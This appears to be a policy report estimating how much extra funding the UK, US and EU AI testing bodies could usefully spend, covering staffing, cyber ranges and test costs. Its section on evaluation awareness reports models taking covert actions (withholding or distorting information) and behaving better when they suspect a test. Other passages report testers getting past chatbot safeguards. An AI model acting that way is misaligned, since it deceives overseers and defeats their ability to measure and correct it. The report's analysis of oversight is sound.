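The range showed that OpenAI's models had improved a great deal since GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show how much further the Astra models could go. The two Astra models differed on it only in speed and cost. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate starts at about 74%. Another 12 successes would raise that lower bound to 86% and cost only about $2,000 in tokens, but it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on the difference.

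Whether money can build harder tests fast enough depends on how long each one lasts:

teams needed = months to build one test ÷ months it stays hard

If a range takes five months to build and stays hard for two and a half months, a body needs two teams building all the time to always have a hard one. With an assumed six people per team and AISI's assumed staff costs, the teams would cost £1.8m to £2.4m a year, or 3% to 4% of AISI's £60m. They would also take up a larger share of its technical staff, about 12 of 100 or so.

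Staggered teams would not have helped with Zero Energy, because AISI misjudged how hard it would be. Building far harder tests as a precaution has a drawback too. Testers learn little from a range that every model fails, and they may not know whether it is difficult or broken. A set of tests that range from easy to hard works better. In May, AISI's set of 95 smaller hacking tasks still showed differences between leading models. On its expert-level tasks GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6% (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The gap between the top two is probably too small to mean much, but the gap between them and the other two is informative.

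AISI can also make Zero Energy harder without starting again. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one Windows defence because it didn't work well with the simulation software (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). A router error gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to reach on their own. For the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test models from both outside and inside the network (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

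Evaluators can also buy tests. SpecterOps, the American security company that helped build Zero Energy, sells dozens of ready-made scenarios and designs custom ones (SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*). Ready-made ranges would suit a small body like CAISI, although developers can buy them too and may train their models on them. More money can therefore shorten the wait for harder tests, but a test may no longer be hard by the time it is ready.

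### Models that can tell they are being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, causes the most trouble in tests of how a model tends to behave. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a joint study of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Special training cut their rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this suspicion made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

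Later developer reports described the same problem. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, said that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. By February 2026, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it decided not to give a formal assessment. It thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it didn't have time to develop.

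Apollo's decision makes sense once the error is broken down. If a model suspects a test in a share a of runs, then:

measured rate = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (rate when not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it thinks they are real and 1% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 80% of test runs. Testers will measure a rate of about 2.8%. With 1,000 runs they will know that figure to within about one percentage point, and with 100,000 runs to within about a tenth of a point, but the rate in ordinary use will still be 10%. More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct the bias caused by the model suspecting a test.

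More money for the science of testing could help. Researchers could build test cases from real conversations and work records, which are harder for a model to recognise as tests, or look inside the model for signs that it suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Both need access as well as money, since developers hold the records of real use and the weights of closed models.

Making tests realistic also conflicts with keeping them secure. Anthropic's new conditions for outside testers, such as cutting internet access by default, are sensible, but they give the model strong hints that it is in a test. Mistaking a real system for a test is dangerous too, as when Mythos 5 took a real network for a simulated one.

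Evaluation awareness does less damage to tests of skill, because a model can hide the ability to break into a network but can't fake a break-in. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes show skill whether or not it knew that the company was fictional, while a failure would have been ambiguous if the model had suspected a test. If a model recognises most of a body's tests, the body could keep its cyber and biology rounds going and move money from the loss-of-control part of the round, priced earlier at about $214,000, into building more realistic tests.

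### Work that others have already done

Besides AISI, the security company Irregular ran outside tests of GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model succeeded in every attempt on two sets of tasks, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a third set, about avoiding detection, the two models were almost level at 52% and 51%. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

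AISI then reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The two findings may be compatible, because "hardened" can mean different things and AISI's range gave the models a head start and had no defenders. Still, someone who had read only Irregular's assessment would probably have underrated the model. Repeating the sets on which it already scored 100% would have added almost no information.

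The value of a second tester depends on how different its mistakes are. If each of two testers misses a dangerous ability with probability m, the chance that both miss it is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two testers each miss a danger 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 9% of the time. If they use identical methods, their mistakes are perfectly correlated and both miss it 30% of the time, so the second tester adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss it about 20% of the time.

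Government testers can avoid repeating a company's mistakes by using secret knowledge, for instance about how weapons are made, and by working independently of the developer. That independence is easy to lose. A former US official told CyberScoop, in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" from AI companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. A tester who relies on such explanations is likely to miss the same problems the company does.

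In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested four widely used chatbots without their developers' knowledge (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*). Investigators got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours each and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. They did not need an agreement with a developer or access to an unreleased model.

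GAO ran one test per chatbot and accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing companies, as MeriTalk reported in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the tests don't show how much the chatbots added. But the tests are a cheap, independent check on whether safeguards work in the products people use, and a body with no access to unreleased models could run more of them.

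In the United States, government bodies may also be duplicating each other's work. Some officials thought the June executive order had directed a new group to do work CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story. In August a senior official at the NSA, which has a key role in the new programme, said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA can bring classified knowledge of hacking that CAISI may lack. If both run similar cyber tests on the same model, CAISI would probably learn more by spending its next dollar on chemistry and biology.

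In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn raised a broader doubt, asking what role government testing plays if AI companies build their own evaluation systems and hire outside firms. One answer is that companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations. This argument is stronger for the AI Office than for CAISI or AISI, because a developer can also legally decline to share a model with either of them.

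Governments could save money by relying on each other's results, but only if they share them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a US official said it was policy to test new American models before foreign partners got them. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. If CAISI had tested the model first and passed on everything it learned, some of AISI's work would have been redundant. Britain can't plan on that while CAISI's assessments stay secret, so paying for its own tests is reasonable even when some repeat American ones.

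### Results that few people see or can act on

People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that in early June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the executive order. CAISI kept evaluating models internally. The White House also had it remove its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Hindustan Times version of the story. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. OpenAI defended CAISI and had called for it to get more resources.

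On 26 June Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He pointed out that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. So a finding could stay secret even from people who could use it to fix a model.

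The letter had little visible effect. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November CAISI, by then renamed, was still not publishing them, the Associated Press reported. That month the administration also declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A temporary pause while new rules were written would have been easy to defend, but after five months it looks more like a policy.

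Extra money for CAISI would therefore buy less than the same money did in 2025, when other researchers could read and challenge its work. Agencies may still use the results, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. As a condition of new funding, a legislator could, for example, require CAISI to publish a summary of each assessment within a set period, leaving out classified details.

AISI can publish but can't order anyone to act. The AI Office can require changes, but it does not appear to have tested any model under its new powers yet.

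AISI has also been slow to respond to at least one parliamentary committee. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. It then offered a date in the conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne said the committee needed the meeting for its inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, and asked for a reply by 15 September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

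This is weak evidence that AISI's findings go unused. The complaint is about a meeting, and the committee's subject is not closely related to AISI's work on hacking and weapons. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office and the news of the big developers' hacking incidents also came in July and August. But legislators could help turn AISI's findings into law, and a few thousand pounds of administrative help would probably do more to reach them than another round of testing.

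### Fixes and early warnings

The best argument for testing without publication or legal powers is that developers fix what testers find. In March, Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer that companies had fixed a large number of vulnerabilities found by AISI before release, but he gave no examples. Two company accounts from September 2025 are more specific.

OpenAI said that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of systems the agent could reach, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that government testers had found a way round its safeguards that worked for many kinds of request, and that it restructured the safeguards instead of patching only that flaw.

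Both companies benefit from looking responsive, and neither account shows what would have happened without the government. Their own staff or another tester might have found the same flaws a month later. But both accounts give concrete details, and a flaw that lets a stranger take over a user's session is worth fixing a month early. Publishing the flaws was unnecessary in both cases and could have been harmful before they were fixed.

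No published account appears to show a government test delaying or stopping a release. The closest case is the US action against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little to do with it. In the formula for a round's value, q is therefore fairly high for repairs to safeguards and close to zero for release dates.

Testing also provides early warning. When AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, the NCSC issued advice alongside them. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Help Net Security reported that he also predicted open models would match Astra's hacking skills during 2027, based on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months. That prediction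 gives defenders a rough deadline, which a developer's safeguards or a licence could not have given them.

Haigh said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also acknowledged that the advice was not new and only the urgency was, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. So AISI's test added urgency, and its value depends on whether organisations patch faster because of it. The NCSC could check by measuring how long they take to fix known flaws before and after such a warning.

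Expert advice can also reach the public when test results don't. On 2 December, Cairncross's office, the NSA and CISA published a joint statement on AI and cryptography, the methods that keep communications and payments secret. Developers had disclosed discoveries that weaken some systems now in use. The agencies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the affected systems (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). A bank can follow the statement's call to speed up upgrades, but it has to trust the agencies' conclusion about the threat.

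Private fixes and warnings are hard to credit in a budget debate because the body can rarely prove them in public. It could keep a confidential log that records, for each finding, the date, the people it told, their response and whether a later test confirmed the repair. An auditor with clearance could then report how many findings led to a change without describing any of them. If most led to no change, the money for the next round of testing would be better spent on the people who are supposed to act on the findings.

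## Estimating how much more each body could use

The rule that the scarcest input sets the number of rounds can now be written in terms of what each round uses:

rounds = min(staff time ÷ staff time per round, models available, computing budget ÷ computing cost per round)

Extra money is usable if it pays for more people, for the other costs of the rounds those people run, or for work that outsiders do well:

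usable extra money = new staff × all-in cost + added rounds × non-staff cost per round + outside money

"New staff" means the average number over the year, after subtracting people who leave, so people hired evenly through the first year count as half their number. "Outside money" covers grants, contracts, test facilities and human studies.

Suppose CAISI hires 20 people, the top of its estimated range, spread evenly over a year, at $385,000 a year each including overheads. In that year they do 10 person-years of work, which costs $3.85m. If they spend half their time on deep rounds, which take two person-years each, they complete two and a half rounds, adding about $0.66m in other costs. CAISI could therefore use about $4.5m more in the first year. Any money beyond that would have to go to outsiders or be spent later.

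### The Institute for Progress model

IFP has published the most detailed costing of a larger CAISI. It grouped the tasks the Trump administration has given the centre into four workstreams and estimated the staff each would need after talking to people at evaluation organisations. It then added support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. It estimates that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26m a year and an "equipped" one, which could do all of these tasks, would cost $84m.

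Removing IFP's additions for overheads, contracts and computing from the $84m leaves a payroll of about $64.7m (84 ÷ 1.10 ÷ 1.18), enough for about 185 people at $350,000 each. The table lists the rest of the payroll as leadership and support, assuming that the four published workstream figures cover only staff costs.

| Part of the $84m | Cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 |
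| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| Leadership and support | $12.7m | 36 |
| Other overheads (10%) | $6.5m | |
| Contracts and grants (10%) | $7.1m | |
| Computing (8%) | $5.7m | |
| **Total** | **$84.0m** | **About 185** |

The leadership and support line looks too large. IFP's own ratio of support to technical staff would add 15 to 25 people to the 149 in the workstreams, for a total cost of $74m to $79m, though that ratio may not include leadership and briefing staff. IFP's public spreadsheet lists the team sizes, so readers can check the 185 figure there before quoting it.

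Only 39 of the 185 people would run evaluations. If they did nothing else, they could complete about 20 deep rounds a year, but their workstream also includes research on how other countries use AI and on what intelligence agencies should collect. The largest workstream also covers standards, such as guidance on designing secure government data centres. A legislator who votes for $84m to get more models tested would therefore also be funding a lot of other work.

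Two assumptions could make the estimate a poor guide to testing. The first is that IFP's engineers can move from building tests to running them. If hard tests stay useful for only months, as AISI's cyber ranges have, many of the 70 engineers will have to keep building, and the number of people running tests won't grow as planned. The second is that every staff member costs the same. Raising or lowering that cost by $50,000 a person changes the total by about $12m.

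The larger version of CAISI would differ from the limited one mainly in the range of its work. A limited CAISI would have about 57 people and would run its core evaluations on new American and foreign models, covering weapons, hacking, propaganda and hidden backdoors. It would hold industry meetings twice a year and send a small team to standards bodies. The extra $58m would let it test more often, run hackathons, work with the defence research agency DARPA and help set up a centre where companies share reports of AI-related attacks.

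### The $850m comparison

IFP calculates that a US centre would get $850m if it received the same share of government spending as the UK's centre. That figure is a weak guide to need, and it also depends heavily on what counts as government spending.

In round figures, total UK public spending is about £1.35 trillion a year, of which departments' budgets make up about £650bn. The rest is mainly benefits, pensions and debt interest. US federal spending is about $7 trillion, of which Congress sets about $1.8 trillion each year through appropriations. Taking AISI's £66m for 2025/26:

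| UK spending used | US spending used | US equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Total, £1.35tn | Total federal, $7tn | About $340m |
| Departmental, £650bn | Total federal, $7tn | About $710m |
| Departmental, £650bn | Annual appropriations, $1.8tn | About $180m |

None of these rows gives $850m. Getting that result requires a UK spending figure of about £540bn, which is close to what departments spend on day-to-day running costs, excluding investment. Comparing that with the whole US federal budget, which includes pensions and health insurance, inflates the result. The first and last rows compare like with like, and they give between a fifth and two fifths of the published figure. Using AISI's newer £60m figure would lower every row by 9%.

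### Other American figures

At a House hearing on 22 July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte said CAISI would probably need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). His bill provides $20m. He had offered an amendment to raise it to $100m but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The House spending ceiling may also have prevented the larger sum, according to Transformer's sources.

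Obernolte has not published a costing, so his figure is best read as a rough judgement of scale. It matches the $100m in his draft Great American AI Act. According to Transformer, that draft would give CAISI the new job of licensing and overseeing the private organisations that audit AI models, so some of the $100m would pay for supervision rather than more tests.

The Federation of American Scientists wants still more, $67m to $155m a year, for a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. That is more than $800,000 per technical employee, nearly twice what IFP allows, partly because the centre would run its own secure computing and advise the president in emergencies. Under the memo's timeline, the centre would recruit those staff between 12 and 18 months after the start.

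The lowest official figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee (2026), which would provide "up to" $15m for fiscal 2027, little more than half of the administration's request. That would match CAISI's funding in fiscal 2026, a third of which was a loan. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported in November that the government was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, so none of these sums is law yet.

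The next table converts the proposals into staff numbers at IFP's overall rate of $454,000 per person, except for the last row, which uses the federation's own staffing. It starts from CAISI's current staff, estimated at 33, and assumes a net gain of 20 people a year.

| Proposal | Per year | Staff | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee | Up to $15m | 33 | Already there |
| Obernolte's bill | $20m | 44 | About 7 months |
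| IFP, limited | $26m | 57 | 14 months |
| Administration's request | $28m | 62 | 17 months |
| IFP, equipped | $84m | 185 | 7 to 8 years |
| Obernolte's estimate | $100m | 220 | 9 years |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67m to $155m | 80 to 150 technical | 2 to 6 years |

The starting estimate of 33 CAISI staff could be wrong. Transformer wrote in July that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. If that refers to AISI's 100 or so technical staff, it fits the estimate. If it refers to all 250 employees, CAISI could have up to 80 staff, but its budget could not pay for nearly that many at IFP's rates, so some would have to be on loan from other agencies.

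A supporter of the $84m plan can reasonably reply that the figure of 20 a year reflects neglect, and that a government that wanted to could do better. AISI's technical team grew by about 40 a year at first, and at that rate CAISI would reach 185 in just under four years. But AISI had special pay, settled leadership and freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy. CAISI has no permanent director, and according to CNA, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage it. It isn't obvious who has to approve each new post and contract.

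Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that the centre needs money to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or short spells in government. Short spells make recruiting easier, but they also make it harder for the centre to grow. If people stay for two years, a centre with 60 staff has to hire 30 a year to stay the same size.

### European figures

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. At the illustrative €100,000 to €200,000 each, reaching 160 would add €12m to €24m a year to the present safety unit's staff costs. This is small beside the budget of a large EU programme, so hiring the staff would be harder than funding them.

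The 160 supervisors would include lawyers and case handlers as well as testers. The figure is closer to the minimum staff needed to enforce the law than to an estimate of testing capacity.

Transformer cites a Centre for Future Generations figure of €46.5m for the Office, compared with the £100m AISI started with. The €46.5m is starting money for all the Office's work, so it can't serve as the base for an annual testing budget.

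### One year and three years

The low and high estimates below both start from each body's present funding, which is £60m for AISI, $15m for CAISI, and about €3m in testing contracts plus existing staff for the AI Office. Both assume that staff spend half their time on deep rounds and the rest on building tests and other work. They also assume that each body can find at most 12 more models or versions a year that merit a deep round, which is roughly the number AISI now tests in a year. The non-staff cost of a round starts at $264,500. It stays constant in the low estimate, while the token part of it triples every year in the high estimate.

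| Assumption | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net new staff a year | 30 to 60 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Cost per person | £150,000 to £200,000 | $385,000 | €100,000 to €200,000 |
| Extra outside money a year | £5m to £21m | $1.3m to $7.6m | €1.5m to €6m |

AISI's staff figures include some support posts on top of the estimated 25 to 40 technical hires. The AI Office's figures subtract five staff a year for departures.

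The estimates for outside contracts and grants are the least certain. For AISI, the low figure is half of the roughly £10m a year it may already spend on grants and its two largest testing contracts. The high figure doubles a higher estimate of that spending, £18m, and adds £3m for two laboratory trials a year. CAISI's low figure doubles its current spending on contracts and grants, as estimated from IFP's percentages, and its high figure covers new tests for three risks and two laboratory trials every year. The AI Office's low figure increases its testing contracts by half, and its high figure triples them.

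| Usable extra money | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | £8m to £29m | $3.5m to $12m | €2m to €9m |
| Third year | £19m to £60m | $12.5m to $39m | €5m to €27m |
| Three years together | £41m to £132m | $24m to $74m | €12m to €50m |

For CAISI, this means a total budget of about $18.5m to $27m in the first year and $27.5m to $54m in the third. The administration's request of $28m is slightly above what the centre could use well in its first year, and the limited version in the IFP plan is just inside the range. The equipped version, at $84m, is above even the third-year range. Using that much would take faster hiring or much more outside work than the high estimate assumes.

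The AI Office could use a few million euros more in its first year. That is a small sum for the Commission, but nearly all of the growth depends on finding people or placing contracts. The Office's last testing tender took about five months from the bid deadline to the start of work.

### How fast AISI could spend £120m

Because the October Budget attached no years to AISI's extra £120m, how much of it AISI could use well depends on the spread:

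| If AISI had to spend £120m over | It could use well |
|---|---|
| One year | £8m to £29m |
| Two years | £22m to £72m |
| Three years | £41m to £132m |

Only the three-year spread fits, and only near the top of the estimated range. Even at the top, £40m in the first year would be too much, because AISI could use at most about £29m that year. Increasing the amount each year, from £20m to £40m to £60m, would keep it at or below the high estimate throughout.

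AISI could also use some of the money without growing. Restoring its budget to the £66m it had in 2025/26 would cost £18m over three years. A pay rise of £30,000 for each of its 100 technical staff would cost another £9m. If token costs tripled each year, continuing to run 12 deep rounds a year would add about £9m more. Together these would cost £36m, raising the low estimate for three years to about £77m, roughly two thirds of the new money. This spending would protect present capacity, which is worth paying for, but ministers might be disappointed that a large part of the increase bought no additional tests.

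The same Budget makes AISI's hiring harder, because it also funds the AI Biosecurity Lab, the cyber vulnerability centre and the unit for rogue AI agents. If these three spent half of their combined £210m on staff over four years, at £175,000 per person per year, they would employ about 150 people, equal to several years of AISI's net growth in technical staff. Many of them would be biologists, security researchers and engineers whom AISI also wants to hire. This competition makes the low hiring figure more likely.

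### What moves the answers most

The next table starts from each low estimate for three years and changes one assumption at a time to its high value.

| Assumption changed | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra outside money | +£48m | +$19m | +€14m |
| Net hiring | +£21m | +$20m | +€7m |
| Token costs triple yearly | +£9m | +$6m | +€5m |
| Cost per person | +£7m | Held fixed | +€5m |

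How much more AISI and the AI Office could use depends most on how much money they can send to outside organizations. For CAISI, hiring and outside money matter about equally over three years, but outside money matters more at first. In the first year it adds about $6m and faster hiring adds about $2m, while by the third year faster hiring adds about $11m. Legislators should therefore ask CAISI about contracts if they want results within a year and about recruitment if they are planning for 2029.

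Access has little effect on these sums because few of the extra rounds reach the limit of 12 a year. It would matter more if developers withdrew. AISI's low estimate, for example, includes 27 extra rounds over three years. Losing all of them would cut the usable money by only about £5m, since most of the money pays for people, but it would remove a much larger share of the work's value.

### Whether outside money raises the ceiling

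People who want larger budgets reasonably answer the point about hiring by noting that a public body can fund people it doesn't employ. IFP thinks much of the work on backdoors and resistance to attack can happen outside government, and that many more people could usefully work on these open research problems. Universities and nonprofits also recruit people who would never join the civil service, or who couldn't because of their nationality.

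The reply is correct but incomplete, and it explains why outside money is such a large part of the high estimates. Each contract still needs someone on staff who can tell good work from bad. The 60 grants in the first round of AISI's Alignment Project average £450,000, or £27m in total. If each grant takes five days a year to oversee, five people apply for every grant, and two reviewers each spend half a day on each application, then choosing and overseeing the grants would take 600 days in the first year. That is a little under three person-years, a small amount of staff time for £27m of work.

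Test-building contracts need closer supervision, because a badly designed test can mislead the people who rely on it. If one technical employee can supervise £3m of outside work a year, the £21m in AISI's high estimate needs seven supervisors, the same staff time as three and a half deep rounds. If the work is harder to judge and each person can supervise only £1m, it needs 21, a fifth of AISI's technical staff. At that point, supervising outside contracts starts to reduce the testing AISI does itself. The same check applies to the AI Office, where two supervisors would be nearly a tenth of the safety unit's minimum of 21 technical staff.

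American bodies face extra paperwork too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites poor oversight of grants in many agencies. The bill would have the Commerce Department's inspector general review grant and contract spending, and require each agency to report any programme that runs more than 10% over its cost. These rules are sensible, but they would burden an office of 33 people more than a large one.

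Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI, as IFP suggests, but the same few people would have to do the work, so this would not raise the amount CAISI could usefully spend. The Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off costs, would suit a cyber range or secure computers but not salaries. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a national AI laboratory, partly because it expects Commerce to face "immense institutional challenges" in doing all that the administration has asked. A laboratory could hire on its own terms, but setting one up would take years.

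Facilities can absorb the largest sums. The secure computing cluster proposed in the Federation of American Scientists memo might need only 128 to 512 processors, but it has to withstand attacks by hostile states. That level of protection takes so long to build that the memo recommends starting to plan immediately. In the meantime, CAISI would borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories. Borrowing first is sensible because it lets a body learn how much secure computing it uses before paying for its own.

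Contractors can't do all of the evaluation work, because they can't test an unreleased model without the developer's agreement or run a classified test without cleared staff. If AISI, CAISI and the AI Office all tripled their contracts in one year, part of the money would go to higher prices for the same small pool of evaluators.

### What overfunding looks like

When a body has more money than it can use well, the first sign is usually an underspend. If AISI spent £85m of a £100m allocation, that would suggest its allocation had grown faster than it could hire. A body may also underspend because it refused to buy something poor, which is not a failure. An underspend does harm when the finance ministry takes it as proof that the body never needed the money and cuts the next year's budget below what the existing staff require.

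The second sign is a rush of contracts near the end of the financial year, driven by fear of that cut. If AISI had to spend the whole £120m in 2027/28, the high estimate would leave about £91m to place. That is more than three times the whole Alignment Project, and supervising it would take 30 people if each oversaw £3m. AISI would have to cut short its competitions, accept weaker bids or buy computing it didn't need. Contract notices would show the change. AISI's research contract on hacking and autonomous abilities attracted 18 bidders in 2025, so a string of large awards in March with one or two bidders each would be a reason to ask questions.

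The late American budget creates the same pressure even without excess funding. If Congress settled the fiscal 2027 budget in January, CAISI would have nine months to spend twelve months' money, and anyone it then decided to hire might not start until the summer.

A body can also spend its whole budget but divert some of it from testing. The House Appropriations Committee included in CAISI's $15m a new grant programme for securing AI chips and verifying their location. The grants may help enforce export controls, but they don't fund model testing. If they took $3m, CAISI would have $12m left for everything else, less than it had in fiscal 2026. The committee also wants NIST to produce a security framework for AI systems and guidance on open-source models, each within 180 days, and CAISI's staff would probably write part of both.

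Something similar could happen in Brussels. Under the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, existing staff would fill some of the new posts. If they came from the safety unit, the AI Office could grow by a quarter and still do less testing than it does now.

Drift is harder to see than an underspend because the accounts look healthy. A legislator could detect it by asking each year how many staff spend most of their time on testing, then dividing the body's budget by that number. If half of CAISI's estimated 33 staff mainly test models, its budget is about $900,000 per tester. If funding doubled and that figure rose to $1.5m, most of the new money would have gone on something other than testers. Token costs or outside tests might account for it, and both can be good uses, but the centre should be able to say how it spent the money.
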